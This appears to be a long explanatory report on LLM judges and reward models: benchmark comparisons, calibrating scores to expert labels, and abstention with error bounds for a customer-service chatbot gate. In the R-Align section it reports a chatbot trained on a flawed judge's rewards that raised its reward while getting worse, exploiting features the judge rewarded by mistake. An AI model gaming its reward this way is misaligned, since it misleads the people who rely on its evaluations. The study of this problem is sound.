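A trained evaluator has the clearest advantage when it has seen many examples of the exact judgement it must make. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) paired stories posted on a Reddit forum in response to the same prompt and counted the one with more upvotes as better. To control for other influences, they required the winner to have been online for less time and balanced the pairs so that longer stories did not win more often. They trained evaluators on 43,827 pairs and tested them on 2,480 pairs of newer stories.

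| Evaluator | Agreement with upvotes |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model, 8 billion parameters | 78% |
| Generative reward model, verdict only | 78% |
| Generative reward model, reasons first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |

The 5-point lead over Claude is too large to be chance in a test of this size. The trained evaluator did worse when it wrote out its reasons, perhaps because readers' taste in stories is hard to put into words. Selecting the training data carefully mattered more than having more of it. A smaller reward model trained on 1.03 million pairs without the length balancing levelled off at 70% and usually preferred the longer story.

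Still, the lead is specific to the forum. Fein and colleagues tested their best model on five other writing benchmarks, which consist largely of edited drafts and text by language models. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them, which is near chance, and 67% on the fifth. They also had the model pick the best and worst of 64 machine-written stories for each of 40 prompts. People preferred its top pick to its bottom pick only 56% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also an old model now, and Fein and colleagues recommend strong general judges for tasks that have no training data.

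Checking a reply against documents is closer to the airline's problem. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) trained small reward models for this task on only 4,000 preference pairs. In most pairs, the preferred answer addresses the question and agrees with the documents, while the rejected one misses the question or makes claims the documents don't support. In the rest, the documents lack the answer, and the preferred response says so. A language model labeled the pairs, so the reward models may have learned some of its mistakes.

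Coman and colleagues report that their best model beat much larger ones, including OpenAI's o1, on ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 answer pairs. However, o1 faced a stricter test. A reward model scores each answer separately and only has to score the right one higher, which it would do half the time by guessing. o1 had to choose the right answer in both orders, which it would do a quarter of the time by guessing. If all of o1's errors were reversals, where it chose correctly in one order but not the other, half of them would be correct in any single order. The third column below adds that half to give the highest accuracy o1 could have had in one order.

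| Type of pair | o1, correct in both orders | o1, upper limit for one order | Best RAGferee model | General reward model (Skywork, 27 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 55.3% | 77.7% | 75.2% | 59.7% |
| Unsupported claims in answers to questions | 84.4% | 92.2% | 87.2% | 76.8% |
| Refusing although the documents have the answer | 96.0% | 98.0% | 92.4% | 88.8% |
| Answering although the documents lack the answer | 48.4% | 74.2% | 81.6% | 23.2% |
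| Needless length in answers to questions | 15.3% | 57.7% | 76.5% | 43.5% |

o1 may have matched or beaten the trained model on unsupported claims. The trained model is clearly better on two rows. One covers cases where the documents don't contain the answer and "I don't know" is the right response, which matters a lot to a company whose chatbot invents rules. The general reward model chose the invented answer in more than three-quarters of those cases, and an 8-billion-parameter version did so in 92%.

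When Coman and colleagues trained the same 24-billion-parameter model on the same kind of pairs without the documents, its overall accuracy dropped from about 75% to 57%. These evaluators return a score without writing any text, so they are fast enough to consider for live traffic.

Other comparisons favour general models. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists RewardBench results for several judges that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of judging. JudgeLM-33B, trained on 100,000 examples, scored 66.6%, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus scored 69.5%. GPT-4o scored 86.7%, and Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model with no training as a judge, scored 86.5%. The fine-tuned judges had matched commercial models in their developers' own tests, but mostly on data similar to their training data.

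Huang and colleagues also trained two small models in different ways on the same preference data. Their own method, Think-J, first uses 707 examples to teach the model to reason about its verdicts, then rewards correct verdicts through reinforcement learning.

| RewardBench accuracy | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 68.8% | 77.4% |
| Fine-tuned to give the verdict | 54.6% | 83.5% |
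| Bradley–Terry | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Think-J | 84.1% | 85.3% |

Training a judge does not always improve it. Bradley–Terry training improved Llama by 15 points but did not improve Qwen, while simple fine-tuning helped Qwen and made Llama much worse.

These failures may not show up on a single benchmark. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models trained as judges did not consistently beat general models. Skywork-Critic-70B scored 90.5% on RewardBench but only 65.8% on JudgeBench. A general reasoning model of the same size, a version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 89.9% and 67.1%. Scores on the same benchmark also vary between testers. Qian and colleagues measured 79.2% for DeepSeek-GRM on RewardBench, while Hu and colleagues list 86.0%.

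Qian and colleagues trained their own evaluator, a 14-billion-parameter model, on discussions among several stronger models. Those models judged pairs of chatbot answers, discussed their disagreements and reached a verdict. The researchers kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the human label, and trained the evaluator to write the whole discussion by itself. It scored 74.5% on JudgeBench and 91.3% on RewardBench. Adapting it to each of their four benchmarks with 200 to 500 labelled examples from related datasets added between 1 and 3.5 points.

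A company could realistically collect a few hundred labels, but the gains are modest. The study also compares the evaluator only with open models of up to 70 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that this method outperforms a well-prompted current frontier model.

### When the chatbot or the questions change

An evaluator trained on one chatbot's answers may do worse on answers from a newer version. Singh and colleagues tested this using math problems with known answers. They divided nine models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a stronger, mostly newer group, which solved 42% to 50%. For each group's answers, they trained nine judges by applying three training methods to each of three base models. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model.

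All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of this drop may occur because a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to spot, regardless of how the judge was trained. Testing judges on the same strong answers controls for this difficulty. In that comparison, judges trained on strong answers were more accurate than those trained on weak ones in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

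Judges adapted more easily from strong models' answers to weak ones than the reverse. On the weaker models' answers, the judges trained on strong answers scored between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above the judges trained on weak ones. An airline that retrains its evaluator for a new chatbot can therefore probably also use it on the old one, for example to compare the two before a release.

A judge trained on weak answers may not need retraining from scratch to evaluate strong ones. Singh and colleagues continued training three such judges on strong answers. For two of them, this brought nearly all the benefit of training a new judge on strong answers. The third was still 3.3 points behind.

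New questions reduced the judges' performance more than new models did. Singh and colleagues gave the judges fresh answers to questions from their training data and to questions they had never seen. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges did worse on the unseen questions, by as much as 10.2 points. The largest of the three base models usually had the largest drop. This is partly good news for a refund chatbot, because customers ask many of the same questions. But accuracy on those questions is weak evidence of how the evaluator will handle a new fare type, and an old label may be wrong after the airline changes a rule.

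### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Two studies from 2026 suggest why trained evaluators can do well on a benchmark and badly elsewhere. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models compare two answers and list the five main reasons for their judgment. Another model then counted how many of the human experts' reasons were on the list.

In one case, a user asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. The experts preferred the second answer because the first left out the name, exceeded the limit and used hashtags, although the second also omitted one idea the user wanted. OpenAI's o3 counted the characters, identified the missing name and gave three of the experts' four reasons. o3-mini also chose the second answer but gave none of the experts' reasons, citing instead its heading "Under 100 Characters", clear labels and an emoji.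 It might have chosen an answer with the same heading even if the advertisement had been 150 characters long.

The two models had similar accuracy overall, but o3-mini's reasons matched people's about half as often as the other model's did. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons. A model with a low figure may still have reasoned well, because it may have found valid points that the experts left out.

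Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured how many of a judge's correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the main point. They call this spurious correctness. These are the results on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written explanations:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Share of those with the wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B, trained evaluator | 74.7% | 59.0% |
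| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |

Gemini's figure probably overstates its performance, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and also decided whether the judges' reasons matched them. Claude and GPT-5 did not have that advantage but still did far better than the specialised evaluator, and they were also more accurate.

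Training on verdicts alone made Qwen3-14B slightly more accurate but its reasons worse. Lai and colleagues fixed this by rewarding the model only when both its verdict and its reasons were right. Wang and colleagues used a similar reward and reached 82% on JudgeBench, 7 points higher than with training on verdicts alone.

Lai and colleagues also tested whether a judge's bad reasons affect a model trained on its rewards. They trained two copies of a smaller chatbot, one with RRM-32B and the other with the untrained Qwen3-14B, which had almost the same accuracy. Both copies' rewards kept rising, but on separate tests the copy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. It had presumably learned to produce the features that RRM-32B rewarded by mistake.

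This problem also affects gates, though less severely. Suppose most of the correct refund answers in the training data include a link to the fare page, and most wrong ones don't. An evaluator that relies on the link will do well on a test set from the same chatbot. If the developers then make the chatbot add the link to every reply, the evaluator will start to pass wrong answers. The same can happen unintentionally if developers keep revising a chatbot until it passes the gate.

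### What sellers claim

Composo, where Lail and Markham work, sells generative reward models as a replacement for LLM judges. It advertises 95% agreement with experts, compared with 70% for LLM judges. EWOR's profile *Composo* instead reports 92% accuracy with less than 1% variance, compared with more than 30% variance for LLM judges. EWOR has supported the company from the beginning.

To use these figures, a buyer needs to know which outputs the experts labelled, how many were failures and how often the experts agreed with each other. EWOR's profile gives none of this. It also doesn't define "variance" or report a recall or false-alarm rate. Those rates matter because a good gate and a poor one can both have 95% agreement or a kappa of 0.80.

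The 70% figure for LLM judges depends on their setup. On RewardBench 2, Composo's own researchers raised GPT-5.4 from 72% to 84% with a one-sentence criterion and eight calls. The advertised figure comes from a different, unspecified test, but this result shows how much a better prompt and more computation for the competing judge can shrink a seller's lead.

Composo's argument is more convincing than its numbers. The company uses medical notes as an example, according to a summary by ZenML, which keeps a database of case studies on language models in production. Software can find the differences between a consultation and the note about it, but deciding which differences matter takes knowledge that clinicians have never written down. A rubric leaves that knowledge out, so a judge may confidently approve a dangerous note. This is a good reason to collect clinicians' labels, but it doesn't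 show that Composo's evaluator has learned what clinicians know.

Splunk states that off-the-shelf judges agree with experts in a specialised field only 64–68% of the time because they lack context. It also says that a single model's accuracy can range from 60% to 95% depending on the prompt. If that range is right, rewriting the prompt can change accuracy by up to 35 points, more than the 25-point advantage over LLM judges that Composo advertises for its product.

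Label Studio, which sells data-labelling software, makes the more modest claim that 100 to 200 human-labelled examples can bring a judge to 85% agreement. The refund judge in the first example agreed with the specialist on 85% of 200 answers but missed a quarter of the failures.

A buyer can use its own labelled answers to test any of these products and count both kinds of error. The airline could quickly identify a bad evaluator with its 200 refund answers, but only 160 of them are acceptable, which is too few to show that an evaluator's false-alarm rate is low enough for live traffic.

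## Fitting scores and cut-offs to an application's own labels

A company can also use labelled answers to adjust its existing evaluator. Engineers often call this domain calibration. The adjustment may be as small as a new cut-off or as large as a model that picks which judges to rely on for each answer.

### From real outputs to a held-out test

Developers should label real outputs, because made-up test cases contain only the mistakes they have already thought of. But if 1% of the refund chatbot's replies fail, 200 replies chosen at random will include about two failures. The airline can find more by labelling every reply that gets a low judge score and a random tenth of the rest. When it calculates error rates, it counts each reply from the random tenth ten times. It can't leave out the higher-scoring replies, because they include all the failures that the judge misses.

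Two or more experts should label the same replies without seeing each other's labels or the judge's scores. If they often disagree, they need to discuss the cases and clarify the criterion before anyone adjusts a judge to match their labels.

The developers then divide the labels into three sets. They study the judge's mistakes on the development set, choose between possible fixes on the validation set, and save the held-out set for a final test. TruLens' *From Judge Scores to Evidence*, a tutorial for an evaluation library, follows this procedure with 72 news summaries that experts had rated for relevance, 24 in each set. On the validation set, one revised rubric improved calibration but worsened several measures of agreement, so the author rejected it. The author also kept all summaries of the same article in one set. The airline should likewise keep near-identical questions together, or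 the final test will partly measure how the judge handles questions its developers have already studied.

Before the final test, the developers freeze everything that affects a verdict: the judge model's version, the prompt, any fitted curve and the cut-off. They run the test only once because the best of several results is likely to be partly luck. For example, if ten rubrics each have a true recall of 75% and make independent errors, the best of them will appear to catch about 85% of 40 held-out failures.

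### Turning scores into probabilities

The simplest adjustment leaves the judge alone and converts its scores into probabilities. Suppose the refund judge gave each of the 200 labelled answers one of five scores. With a cut-off of 80, it flags the two lowest groups, which contain 30 of the 40 failures, as before. The last three columns show the chance of failure that each fitting method assigns to a score:

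| Judge's score | Answers | Failures | Observed failure rate | Linear correction | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 14 | 70% | 67% | 78% | 70% |
| 70 | 30 | 16 | 53% | 39% | 36% | 53% |
| 80 | 40 | 3 | 8% | 26% | 18% | 9% |
| 90 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 12% | 8% | 9% |
| 100 | 60 | 2 | 3% | −2% | 4% | 3% |

The linear correction is the straight line that best fits the labels, here 1.37 − 0.0139 × score. It gives a score of 100 a negative chance of failure, which is impossible. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped logistic curve, which always stays between 0 and 1:

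chance of failure = σ(a + b × score)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the best fit has a = 5.80 and b = −0.0911. Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of failure never rises as the score rises. In the labels, the failure rate rises between scores of 80 and 90, so the method merges those two groups and gives both their combined failure rate, 8 out of 90.

The choice of method can change which replies the gate blocks. With the airline's costs of $800 and $8, the gate should block any reply with more than about a 1% chance of being wrong. After Elkan's conversion to live traffic, where 1% of replies fail, a score of 80 corresponds to a 1.4% chance of failure under the linear correction, 0.9% under Platt scaling and 0.4% under isotonic regression. The gate would therefore block these replies only under the linear correction. Blocking them raises recall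 from 75% to 83% but also raises the false-alarm rate from 12.5% to 36%.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found Platt scaling the most robust default, while isotonic regression overfitted when there were few distinct scores. Judges often produce only a few, as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's experiment. Isotonic regression can also lose information by merging scores. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues applied it to Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores for summaries. Many 5s became 4s, and the rank correlation with people's scores on one dataset fell from 0.62 to 0.54. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 expert evaluations to correct judges that marked too harshly. The average gap between judges and experts disappeared, but the top mark was still 5, so the corrected scores covered a narrower range.

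### Why fitting cannot separate good from bad

A strictly increasing function f never changes the order of its inputs. If answer A has a higher score than answer B, it still does after fitting, and a cut-off of t on the fitted scores flags the same answers as a cut-off of f⁻¹(t) on the original ones. The linear correction and Platt scaling both turn the judge's score into a strictly increasing estimate of the chance that an answer is acceptable. The airline therefore has the same options before and after fitting:

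| Scores the gate flags | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 4% |
| 70 and below | 75% | 12.5% |
| 80 and below | 83% | 36% |
| 90 and below | 95% | 64% |

No curve can give this judge a recall of 75% with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Isotonic regression removes the option of a cut-off between 80 and 90, because it maps both scores to the same value. Fitting separate curves for refunds and baggage can change how a refund answer ranks against a baggage answer, but not how two refund answers rank against each other.

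*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) shows that a good fit can mean little. It compares 33 judge set-ups with 4,501 human ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks. The raters had experience in the relevant occupation, and a 7 on the nine-point scale meant that a response was good enough to use without edits. The raters accepted 61% of the responses, while the judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3%, for Claude Opus 4.7, to 98%.

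Isotonic regression removed almost all of the average difference in scores, but the fitted scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Some of the remaining variation may come from disagreement among workers, since each response had only one rating. When Lyu and Thompson fitted the scores to the average rating and applied the cut-off of 7, the acceptance rate was typically still wrong by 10.7 percentage points. Fitting the probability of acceptance directly reduced the error to at most 0.1 points, but a constant prediction that ignored the judge did about as well.

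### Methods that can change the order

To separate good answers from bad ones more sharply, developers have to change what the judge looks for or combine its scores with other information.

Developers can rewrite the rubric after reading the judge's mistakes. In the TruLens experiment, the original judge gave too high a score to summaries that repeated information or mixed the main story with peripheral details. The new rubric awarded up to six points for the central content, three for supporting context and one for focus. On the held-out set, the average error fell from 0.127 to 0.103 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank correlation with experts barely changed, from 0.890 to 0.896, so the new rubric had mostly rescaled the scores without changing how the judge ranked the summaries.

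At the old cut-off, the new judge passed four of the 11 poor summaries instead of two, and kappa fell from 0.83 to 0.66. The two extra errors could be due to chance, but developers should still choose the cut-off again on the validation set after every change to the rubric.

Developers can also put expert-scored examples in the prompt. Lail found that a single example added almost nothing once the judge scored each answer eight times, but those examples came from a general benchmark. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) used examples from the task itself, assessing health advice in Indian languages. With human-rated examples in its prompt, a fine-tuned 24-billion-parameter model reached a correlation of 0.18 with people's scores. A linear rescaling based on the same kind of labels never matched this, so the examples did more than correct the scale. The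 rescaling was also unreliable with fewer than about 40 labels. But the result comes from one model, and a correlation of 0.18 is far too weak for a gate.

According to ZenML, Composo's system searches past expert judgements and corrections for examples similar to each new case and adds them to the judge's prompt. Suppose a patient has blood in their urine and the medical note omits a recent trip. The omission hardly matters if the trip was to France, but a patient who went to Lake Malawi may have caught schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, from the water. A fixed rubric can't list every trip that matters, but a similar earlier case could alert the judge to this one. Composo says this method found substantially more errors than a frontier model with a detailed rubric, but ZenML's summary gives no figures.

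A third approach is to learn how much weight to give each score. In *LLM-Rubric* (2024), Hashemi and colleagues had a judge answer several questions about a text, then trained a small network to predict people's overall ratings from the answers. Sprejer and colleagues took the same approach with their model, which combined ten criterion scores.

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, used learned weights to combine the scores of seven judges. On LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction following, fitting a curve to the plain average of the scores gave a mean squared error of 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Learned weights reduced the error to 0.181. On RewardBench and Chatbot Arena comparisons, the weights made almost no difference.

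The weights can also vary from answer to answer. Li and colleagues, who work at the bank Wells Fargo, call their version Jury-on-Demand. For each of ten judges, they train a model to predict whether its score will be close to a person's, based on features such as the text's length, complexity and topic. The system then selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability for each answer and gives the more reliable ones more weight. Li and colleagues used 60% of their labelled data for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. These are the rank correlations with people on whether answers were faithful to retrieved documents:

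| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Plain average of ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 |
| Fixed weights learned by regression | 0.65 |
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 |

Fixed weights brought most of the improvement over the plain average. On the completeness of summaries, averaging the best four or five judges scored 0.48, while Jury-on-Demand scored 0.43 to 0.47, depending on jury size. Li and colleagues also tested the method on seven data sources missing from its training data. It beat the plain jury on six, so what it learns about judges partly carries over to new material.

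### A test on voice agents

In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (August 2026), Singh, Purwar and Srivastava of the software company Sprinklr tested whether a simple correction could make LLM judges' scores match people's. Three people scored 242 customer-service conversations in retail and telecoms, as did GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The voice agents ran in three set-ups that gave them different amounts of information about the customer.

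For each metric, the researchers divided one annotator's average score by the judge's. If this ratio stays about the same across set-ups and judges, developers can multiply the judge's average by it to estimate the annotator's.

| Metric | Ratio in telecoms | Ratio in retail |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient use of turns | 0.83–0.97 | 0.76–0.90 |
| Asking for necessary confirmations | 1.00–1.13 | 0.73–0.96 |
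| Accuracy of order numbers and other key details | 1.68–1.81 | 0.99–1.39 |
| Customer effort (repetitions and corrections) | 0.47–0.56 | 0.44–0.53 |
| Avoiding unnecessary confirmations | 2.14–4.30 | 0.49–1.93 |
| Turns needed to recover from an error | 1.51–6.06 | 0.79–2.27 |
| Reaching the goal after a speech-recognition error | 0.12–0.27 | 0.38–0.66 |
| Confirming before irreversible actions | 4.03–6.08 | 1.19–1.75 |
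| Asking for confirmation when safety requires it | 3.07–5.64 | 1.06–1.63 |

For the first four metrics, the ratio of judge scores to human scores was fairly stable within each domain. The judges' scores for customer effort, for example, were always about twice the human ones, so halving them would give a good estimate of the average. No single factor works for unnecessary confirmations or recovery turns.

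The safety metrics had the largest gaps between human and judge scores. One metric measures the share of irreversible actions, such as cancellations and charges, that the agent carried out only after the customer explicitly agreed. In telecoms, the annotator's average was 0.99, while the judges' averages were about 0.19. The annotator therefore found that the agents almost always got agreement first, while the judges found that they usually didn't. Singh and colleagues describe the human raters as stricter, but by their own definition of the metric, the judges were stricter. A gate that relied on these judges would have raised many false alarms.

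Singh and colleagues trace part of the problem to calls that the agent should hand over to a person, such as those about a locked SIM card. The judges sometimes credited the agent for the handover and sometimes penalised it for leaving the task unfinished. All three annotators gave telecoms averages of about 0.8 or higher on both safety metrics. Multiplying the judges' scores by five would correct their average but wouldn't show which calls were unsafe, so people still have to review safety.

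The researchers see strong support for a linear correction to each metric in retail, where human and judge averages across ten metrics had correlations of 0.91 and 0.94. In telecoms, the correlations were only 0.30 and 0.59. One metric, a count of turns, inflates the retail correlations because its values are much larger than the rest. Without it, they are about 0.70 and 0.76. More importantly, a live gate would need corrections that work for individual calls, and the study can't show whether they would because it compares averages.

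### How many labels

A few dozen labels are enough for the simplest adjustments. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) adjusted the confidence scores of a model that makes several types of decision. A one-number adjustment needed 10 labels per type to reduce the calibration error by about a third, while Platt scaling needed 20 and isotonic regression 80. More flexible methods need far more labels. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a linear correction did at least as well as a neural network when both had 100 labels, but the network was better on every measure when both had 1,500.

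Panels need labels for choosing the judges, fitting the weights and comparing the resulting candidates. Zhu and colleagues suggest a ratio of 1:2:1, so 200 labels would become 50, 100 and 50, with the held-out set on top. Other ratios gave almost the same results in their tests. The value of extra labels for fitting varied widely:

| Benchmark | Error with the fewest fitting labels | Error with the most fitting labels |
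|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 0.221 (20 labels) | 0.183 (300 labels) |
| SummEval | 0.051 (32 labels) | 0.044 (800 labels) |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.237 (50 labels) | 0.232 (400 labels) |
| RewardBench | 0.022 (50 labels) | 0.023 (800 labels) |

These counts leave out another 200 to 600 labels that the researchers used to choose judges and compare candidates.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a table that records the average human label for every combination of verdicts. Seven judges with three possible verdicts each can produce 2,187 combinations, and a small label set lacks most of them. Simple weights had a lower error than the table in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The table had the lower error on artificial data where the right answer depended on a complicated interaction between judges and there were enough labels to learn that interaction.

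With very few labels, searching for the best method can give worse results than choosing a standard one in advance. When Zhu and colleagues had 64 labels in total, the standard method had a lower error on all four benchmarks than the method the search selected.

A gate for rare failures needs more labels than these figures suggest, because two failures are too few to fit it well. At a base rate of 1%, the airline would have to label about 4,000 random replies to find 40 failures. Sprinklr's annotators labelled 10 to 15 conversations a day, and at that pace one person would need 270 to 400 working days to label 4,000. Refund replies are quicker to check than voice calls, but the airline would still save a lot of work by labelling a larger share of the low-scoring replies than of the rest.

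### When experts disagree or change their minds

All these methods treat the experts' labels as correct, but experts disagree. In the voice-agent study, the three annotators disagreed most on recovery turns, unnecessary confirmations and reaching the goal after a speech-recognition error. In one telecoms set-up, their average counts of recovery turns were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. A correction fitted to the first annotator's labels would be badly wrong for the third. Singh and colleagues conclude that people need a clearer rubric for these metrics too.

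Human disagreement does not explain all of a judge's errors, however. Mukherjee and colleagues compared five judges with three human raters on everyday questions in eight Indian languages:

| Criterion | Correlation between two people | Correlation between a judge and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.21 |

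The two columns are close only for completing the task, the one criterion with a checkable answer. If judges were only as inconsistent as people, the columns would be about equal for every criterion. The airline's refund deadline is also checkable, so its experts can settle most disagreements about it by reading the fare rules, but they have no such document for tone.

Experts may also revise their standards as they see more cases. Composo argues that standards change as guidelines and models do, although ZenML's summary includes no measurements of this. The airline can measure it by having its specialist relabel some old replies. If the specialist's standards have changed, the specialist needs to relabel all the earlier replies, including the held-out set, before the developers fit scores or cut-offs.

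Composo's method uses each new correction on the next call, without retraining. But every correction changes the judge, so earlier results on held-out cases gradually become out of date. The developers would have to repeat the test regularly and keep the held-out cases out of the collection from which the judge retrieves examples.

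## Abstention with a statistical bound on error

With abstention, or selective judging, an LLM judge decides only the cases where it is likely to be right. Each verdict gets an uncertainty score. If the score is below a cut-off, the verdict stands; otherwise, the case goes to a person or a stronger check. With enough labelled cases, the judge's owners can also put an upper limit on the error rate among the verdicts that stand, although a judge can stay within that limit and still miss every failure.

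### Measuring uncertainty

The most direct measure uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to its possible next words. Suppose a judge must answer "True" or "False" and gives "True" a probability of p. The entropy of the two options,

U = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

is 0 when the judge is certain and 0.69 when it is evenly split. At p = 95%, it is 0.20.

Anthropic's interface for Claude doesn't offer these probabilities, and requests for them fail on OpenAI's reasoning models (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*). The owners can instead run the judge several times and measure how often its answers agree. This score is coarse, since five verdicts can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested this score with two small Qwen judges that compared chatbot answers. In five of six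 tests, agreement was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Asking the judges to state their confidence worked no better.

Disagreement between a judge's runs is more informative if the prompt changes each time. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) runs the judge five times, with a different set of human preferences in each prompt, to simulate five annotators with different tastes. The judge's confidence is the average of the five probabilities. For GPT-4-turbo on chatbot answers, this average predicted the judge's errors with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the probability from a single run.

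### Choosing the cut-off

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a later paper by the three researchers behind SCOPE, applies abstention to judges that check factual answers. They run the judge on a calibration set and record how uncertain each verdict was and whether it was right. For a given uncertainty cut-off, they count the number of accepted verdicts, m, and the number of those that are wrong, w.

The observed error rate, w/m, may be low by luck, so they calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper bound. This is the error rate R at which a sample of m cases would have only a 5% chance of containing w errors or fewer:

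P(Binomial(m, R) ≤ w) = 5%

If the cut-off is fixed in advance, the true error rate is at most R with 95% confidence. The researchers choose the cut-off that accepts the most verdicts while keeping R at or below a target.

Suppose the airline accepts the refund judge's verdict only on answers that it scored 100. Of the 200 labelled answers, 60 had that score, and 2 of those were failures. The observed error rate is 3.3%, but the upper bound is 10.1%. The airline therefore can't promise an error rate of 10% or less, even for the highest-scoring answers.

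A judge may be uncertain because it lacks a fact, so the method includes a second attempt. If the first verdict is too uncertain, the system searches the web for the original question, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the judge again. An airline would search its fare rules instead of the web. The second verdict has its own cut-off, and the case goes to a person only if this verdict is also too uncertain. Once both cut-offs are fixed, each accepted case is still either right or wrong, independently of the others, so the same bound applies.

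### Coverage at different targets

The researchers tested four small open judges on two models' answers to general-knowledge questions. One of the answering models, Qwen3-8B, was also a judge. They divided 2,000 questions from each of four datasets evenly between calibration and testing, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. In all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset, the average error among accepted verdicts was at or below the target. But a company calibrates only once, and the average doesn't show how many of the individual splits met the target.

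These results are for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers. In each of the last four columns, the first figure is the coverage in the main results, and the second is the coverage after a correction for trying many cut-offs:

| Dataset | Error with web results and no abstention | 5% target | 10% target | 15% target | 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 16% | 12% / 0% | 63% / 1% | 91% / 64% | 100% / 93% |
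| PopQA | 12% | 0% / 0% | 87% / 0% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 100% |
| Natural Questions | 21% | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 24% / 0% | 82% / 5% |
| HotpotQA | 24% | 0% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 49% / 0% | 74% / 30% |

Some of the high coverage comes from loose error targets. The judge with web results was wrong on only 16% of TriviaQA cases and 12% of PopQA cases, so it could decide every case and still meet a 20% target. With a 5% target, it decided 12% of the TriviaQA cases and none of the others.

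The correction is necessary because the researchers choose the pair of cut-offs with the highest coverage from many pairs. Each pair's bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chosen pair may have the highest coverage only by luck. With 1,000 calibration cases, there can be up to a million pairs. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% chance by that number, and a 5% target error rate then requires at least 328 accepted verdicts without an error, instead of 59. The main results omit the correction, so the paper's proof doesn't cover them. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary because neighbouring cut-offs accept almost the same verdicts. The researchers expect that a valid method could reach coverage much closer to the uncorrected figure than to the corrected one.

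The second attempt raised coverage on HotpotQA from 5% to 74% at the 20% target. About three-quarters of that gain came from the second prompt itself, not the web evidence the researchers credit, because coverage reached 57% when they left the space for search results empty. They also improved the uncertainty score by training a small add-on to the judge to predict its errors, which raised coverage on HotpotQA at the 10% target from 4% to 44%.

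The bound's reliability depends on the accuracy of the labels. In the main results, another small language model labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference, so strictly speaking the bound limits disagreement with that model. When the researchers instead required an exact match with the reference, a larger judge's coverage on Natural Questions at a 15% error target fell from 56% to zero.

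### Bounds on disagreement with people

Jung et al. and SCOPE apply abstention to judges that choose the better of two answers. Their bounds limit how often an accepted choice differs from a person's preference, not how often the judge accepts a false refund rule.

Jung and colleagues test cut-offs in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first whose upper bound on error exceeds the target. They can end up with a cut-off that is too loose only if the first one that is truly too loose passes its test, and the chance of that is no more than the error probability they allowed for a single test. They therefore need no further correction for the number of cut-offs.

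They also pass uncertain cases from a cheap judge to more expensive ones, in this case from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. On summaries, they aimed for 90% agreement with people and a 90% chance of reaching it:

| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without abstention | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, cut-off chosen from the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges, cut-offs chosen from the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

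The second row shows why owners should not rely on the observed error rate. The cut-off looked good enough on the calibration set, but the judge missed the target on new cases in more than half of the 1,000 splits. Using the upper bound with three judges fixed this and reduced coverage by only 2 points.

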